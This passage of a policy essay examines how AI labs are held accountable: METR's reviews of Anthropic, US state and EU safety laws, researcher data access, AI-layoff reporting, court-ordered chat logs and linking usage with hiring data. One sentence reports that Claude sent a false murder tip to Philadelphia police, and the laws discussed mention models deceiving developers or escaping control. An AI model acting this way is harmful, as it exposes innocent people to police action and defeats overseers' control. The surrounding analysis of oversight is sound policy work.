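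Outside reviewers can also find simple mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company changed in response.

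METR had much more access for the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But a company that can drop a check partway through could do so when the results start to look bad. METR was at least able to tell the public that the check had been planned and dropped.

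METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Assessments like this still require Anthropic's permission, though, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

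Personal ties are another concern. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points to these statements and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews have been too critical for it to be a mouthpiece for Anthropic, but friendships could still influence which questions an evaluator pursues, and readers would find that harder to detect than a softened conclusion.

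Evaluators with more access are also more attractive targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. A lab could still reasonably ask an evaluator to examine its most valuable secrets on the lab's own computers.

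In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority the evaluator METR has over it. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their questions.

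The same month, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Mythos 5.1 before release. METR had been able to test the same model for ten working days.

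## What laws and governments can require

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute because the testing was voluntary. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union give labs less choice, but they are about safety, and none requires a lab to publish what people use its models for or how the models affect jobs. The few rules on AI and jobs apply to employers instead. The most ambitious is a New York bill that the governor had not yet signed in September 2026.

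### What labs must disclose about safety

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping human control.

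New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version copies most of the wording of California's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It sets the same threshold of 50 casualties as California, not the 100 reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0.

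| | What labs publish | What they send to the government | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same (framework from 2028), plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | The same | 72 hours |
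| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Summary of each model's training material | Technical documents on request, and incident reports | "Without undue delay" |

In all three states, the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

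*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the US think tank IAPS, points out that California, New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all require reports on the risks of internal use. The states expect a summary every three months. A lab may keep a model to itself for less time than that. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a lab that started using such a model the day after filing a summary could announce it about seven weeks before the next summary was due. California lets the lab choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to one.

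The public won't see these summaries or the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Each state will publish a yearly overview of incidents without naming the companies, starting with California in 2027.

Only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each large developer has followed the law. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. METR has seen more of Anthropic's data than such an auditor might, but it needed Anthropic's permission, whereas developers covered by the Illinois law can't decline the audit.

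SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The law doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the recipients, so it would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR. It also wouldn't protect an economist who told a newspaper that a lab had buried a study of job losses. New York's amended law has no section on whistleblowers.

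### What the safety laws leave out

A California law requires labs in the state to list a model's "intended uses" when they release it. A lab could write "general assistance" without disclosing that a tenth of users ask about their health. The California Legislature noted in the law's preamble that labs research the effects of their technology and that more information would benefit public trust, but the law doesn't require labs to publish that research.

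The states' definition of a serious incident is just as narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals a model or a lab loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police fits none of these, so Anthropic would have had no deadline for reporting it. A lab would also not have to report that a million of its users showed signs of suicidal planning.

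The EU's definition is wider, because a single death or serious harm to one person's health can count if an AI system's malfunction led to it. The Commission could therefore learn of a suicide that involved a chatbot through an incident report. But like news stories, reports of individual cases don't give a rate.

Regulators have some power to require more. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements that promote "safety and transparency". It could probably use this power to require figures on dangerous advice, but requiring figures on hiring would be much harder to justify under a safety law. The number of registered users is one of the EU AI Act's criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, so the Commission has a reason to ask for user numbers, but not for data on what those users do.

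Proposals for a US federal law have the same focus. Under *The Frontier Act*, a House bill from Representative Lori Trahan, licensed outside assessors would review how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic's proposal covers safety frameworks, test results and whistleblowers. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praised SB 53 for preventing labs from quietly abandoning their voluntary commitments as competition intensifies. The same argument applies to usage data, since Anthropic could end the Economic Index without breaking any of these laws.

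### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers the non-public data they need for a project once a national regulator has approved it. Anthropic's pilot partners had no such right. A platform or search engine can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it can't refuse because it objects to the research question.

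This right applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot can be covered by Article 40 as part of such a service, as Grok is on the social network X, or the Commission can designate it as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. Even with that designation, researchers might get data only about searches and not about the rest of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

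Article 40 is also limited to research on "systemic risks", which include illegal content and threats to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. A researcher could use it to study how a chatbot responds to people in crisis, but probably not to study whether accountants who use the chatbot stop hiring trainees.

### Reporting rules for employers

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring employers to notify workers in writing if AI is responsible for a mass layoff (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). By December, three states had such disclosure rules, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

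Employers already sometimes blame AI when they announce layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks these announcements, and Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of the total. In the same months of 2025, the number was 54,694. Part of the increase may reflect changes in what companies choose to say. A struggling company might blame AI rather than falling sales, and another might not mention AI to avoid bad publicity.

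Layoff notices also miss slower hiring, because a company that stops recruiting trainees has no layoffs to report. Slower hiring is the change with the best evidence so far. Payroll records and Anthropic's studies suggest that companies in fields exposed to AI have mostly slowed their hiring of young people.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), known as the AI Labor Information Act, would apply to businesses in the state that are publicly traded or have more than 50 employees. Every March, they would have to estimate how many workers had lost or gained jobs or hours because of AI in the previous year, and how many vacancies the business had left unfilled. They would also have to describe what they used AI for, how often and for how long. Of these measures, this one comes closest to requiring data on ordinary use, but the data would come from the labs' customers.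 A lab with more than 50 employees that does business in New York would also have to report on its own workforce.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), it will be the first requirement of its kind in the United States if Hochul signs it. She had not signed it by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were pressing her to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a similar federal bill in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor.

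New York would have 120 days after the March deadline to publish its summary, so a vacancy that a company left unfilled in January would show up almost 18 months later. The estimates would also be hard to interpret, because the bill counts any job lost "in full or in part" to AI. A shop that cut ten jobs mainly because sales had fallen and partly because a chatbot now answered customers' questions would report all ten.

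An opponent quoted by The Post-Journal (2026) said it isn't clear whether a job is lost when a business owner writes an advert with ChatGPT instead of hiring a marketer. The opponent suggested that the state survey employers instead of making them all report. A survey would be cheaper. If 20% of employers had left posts unfilled because of AI, a random sample of 2,000 would usually give a result within about two percentage points of that. But a survey wouldn't settle what counts as a lost job, and employers could ignore it unless the law required them to answer.

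### Official surveys and their gaps

Some statistical agencies can compel businesses to provide specific data. The UK's Office for National Statistics has this power under the Digital Economy Act 2017, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) describe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. A compulsory survey of a sample of employers would avoid both the low response rates of a voluntary survey and the cost of making every employer report.

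The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. A bank where two people use a chatbot and a bank where everyone does would both answer yes, so the results show how many firms use AI but not how much they use it. The Current Population Survey records people's jobs, but Anthropic had to add its own measure of AI use before it could compare workers who were exposed to AI with those who weren't. Payroll tax records cover almost all employees, but in most US states they include wages but not occupations.

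### Agreements with governments

Governments can also ask labs for data without passing a law. Anthropic has signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government on AI safety and research. Such memoranda usually aren't legally binding, so either side can withdraw.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a group of AI companies, including leading labs, voluntarily committed to sharing anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing such figures, so the commitment matters most for companies that were not. It didn't set common definitions, and a company that publishes one vague chart a year could reasonably say it had met the commitment.

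Under existing agreements, labs let government institutes in the UK and the US test models before release. Stein and colleagues suggest building on these agreements so that labs also share data on how people use the models after release. They warn that this works only as long as relations are good, and that the companies most willing to cooperate may not be typical.

### Conversations handed over in lawsuits

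A court can force a company to hand over users' conversations, which no researcher has received from OpenAI. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November, Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

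That is about 20 times as many conversations as OpenAI and Anthropic each used for their large studies in 2025. But the order lets only the two sides' lawyers and experts examine them, and only for the lawsuit. The public will learn what the parties put in their court filings, and each side will choose the examples that help its case.

Users had no say in the order, and removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, as Zaman and Garimella's experiments with ChatGPT histories showed. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness in the summer of 2025 may have assumed it was gone when OpenAI was keeping it for a court. The same could happen if a law required labs to keep data for regulators.

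### Linking company data with official records

Labs know how much people use AI, and governments know who has been hired, but neither can easily tell whether AI use affects hiring. Stein and colleagues propose that governments combine the two kinds of data. They list data that governments could request, including the volume of AI use by industry and by region. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, which shows that private companies can regularly supply data for official statistics.

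Linked data could show whether heavy AI use in an occupation comes before a fall in hiring. For accounting, every large AI company could tell a statistical agency the monthly token use of each accounting firm it serves. The agency would match these totals to the firms' payroll records and compare heavy users with light users. This method wouldn't require reading conversations or using a classifier to guess users' jobs, so it would avoid the mistakes that Bick and colleagues found in matching conversations to occupations.

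The table shows what the agency might find if the heavy users had all started using AI at the end of the second year.

| Trainees hired per 100 staff | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 11.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Light users | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In year 2, before the heavy users adopted AI, their trainee hiring fell by 1.5 per 100 staff, while light users' hiring didn't fall. In year 3, it fell by three per 100 staff at the heavy users and by one at the light users, a difference of two. If the heavy users' earlier decline would have continued anyway, it accounts for 1.5 of that difference and AI appears to account for the other 0.5. A study that began in year 2 would have missed the earlier decline and attributed the whole difference to AI, making the effect look four times as large.

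One lab's data wouldn't be enough. An accounting firm that switched from ChatGPT to Claude would appear in OpenAI's data to have stopped using AI. Data from more labs would still have gaps. If an accountant uses bookkeeping software built on Claude, Anthropic may see only the software company's account. As Stein and colleagues point out, a business can also run an openly available model on its own computers, so that no AI company has a record of its use. The agency would then count some heavy users as light ones, which would make any effect of AI look smaller.

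Firms might object to the government knowing how much AI they buy and from whom, but statistical agencies already hold equally sensitive data on wages and sales. When agencies collect data for statistics, US law generally prohibits them from passing it on for use against the business concerned. The larger risk is that an agency that promises labs complete confidentiality ends up protecting them. Stein and colleagues warn of this risk, and an agency could reduce it by announcing its questions in advance and publishing every answer.

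### Mandates compared with voluntary release

A mandate could make figures comparable only if it set the definitions. OpenAI reports messages and Anthropic mostly reports conversations, but a regulator could require both to use the same unit and categories. The state safety laws instead let each lab decide how to describe its approach to risk, so two labs can comply with very different documents. However, Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare.

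Voluntary release lets labs measure new things quickly. A regulator writing rules in 2024 would have required figures on chat messages and might not have thought of agents. Fixed rules can also discourage labs from looking for problems. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a lab that carries out fewer assessments has less to report.

Cost is a weak objection for large labs. Most of the cost is probably staff time and legal review, as in Anthropic's pilot, and a company with revenue above $500 million can afford that.

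Smaller companies would find these costs harder to bear, and the state laws exempt them from most duties. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic risk, which depends on how capable a model is, but less sense for usage data. A companion app that millions of lonely people use daily may run on another company's model and earn well under $500 million. Its records would reveal far more about emotional dependence than those of a coding assistant with ten times the revenue. A threshold based on the number of users, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would suit usage data better.

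In the United States, constitutional free speech protections also limit what governments can require. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about possible mistakes, partly because it might have violated those protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish the number of users would be easier to defend than one to publish how many are "emotionally dependent", because people disagree about what that term means.

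The most serious objection to mandates is that they could give the state access to private conversations. A rule that required only totals would not do that by itself, but a regulator that doubted a total would want to check it, and the obvious way is to read some of the conversations. The Illinois audit is a model for avoiding this. An independent auditor could read a sample of conversations at the company, check the labels and leave without copies. The government, including the police, would learn only whether the total was right, though the auditor would still have read some private conversations.

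AI companies already report some conversations to the police without being asked. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic alerted the authorities that she had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and the account's owner killed eight people in Canada the following February. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and examines 27 public documents from six major US companies. It found that none of the companies disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to contact the police, or whether it would tell the user afterwards.

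A law could require companies to publish how many conversations they pass to the police each year and how many of these reports turn out to be false alarms. Companies could count the reports without a classifier, but they would need the police to tell them which were false alarms. The totals wouldn't identify anyone, and users could use them to judge how likely it is that something they tell a chatbot will be passed to the police.
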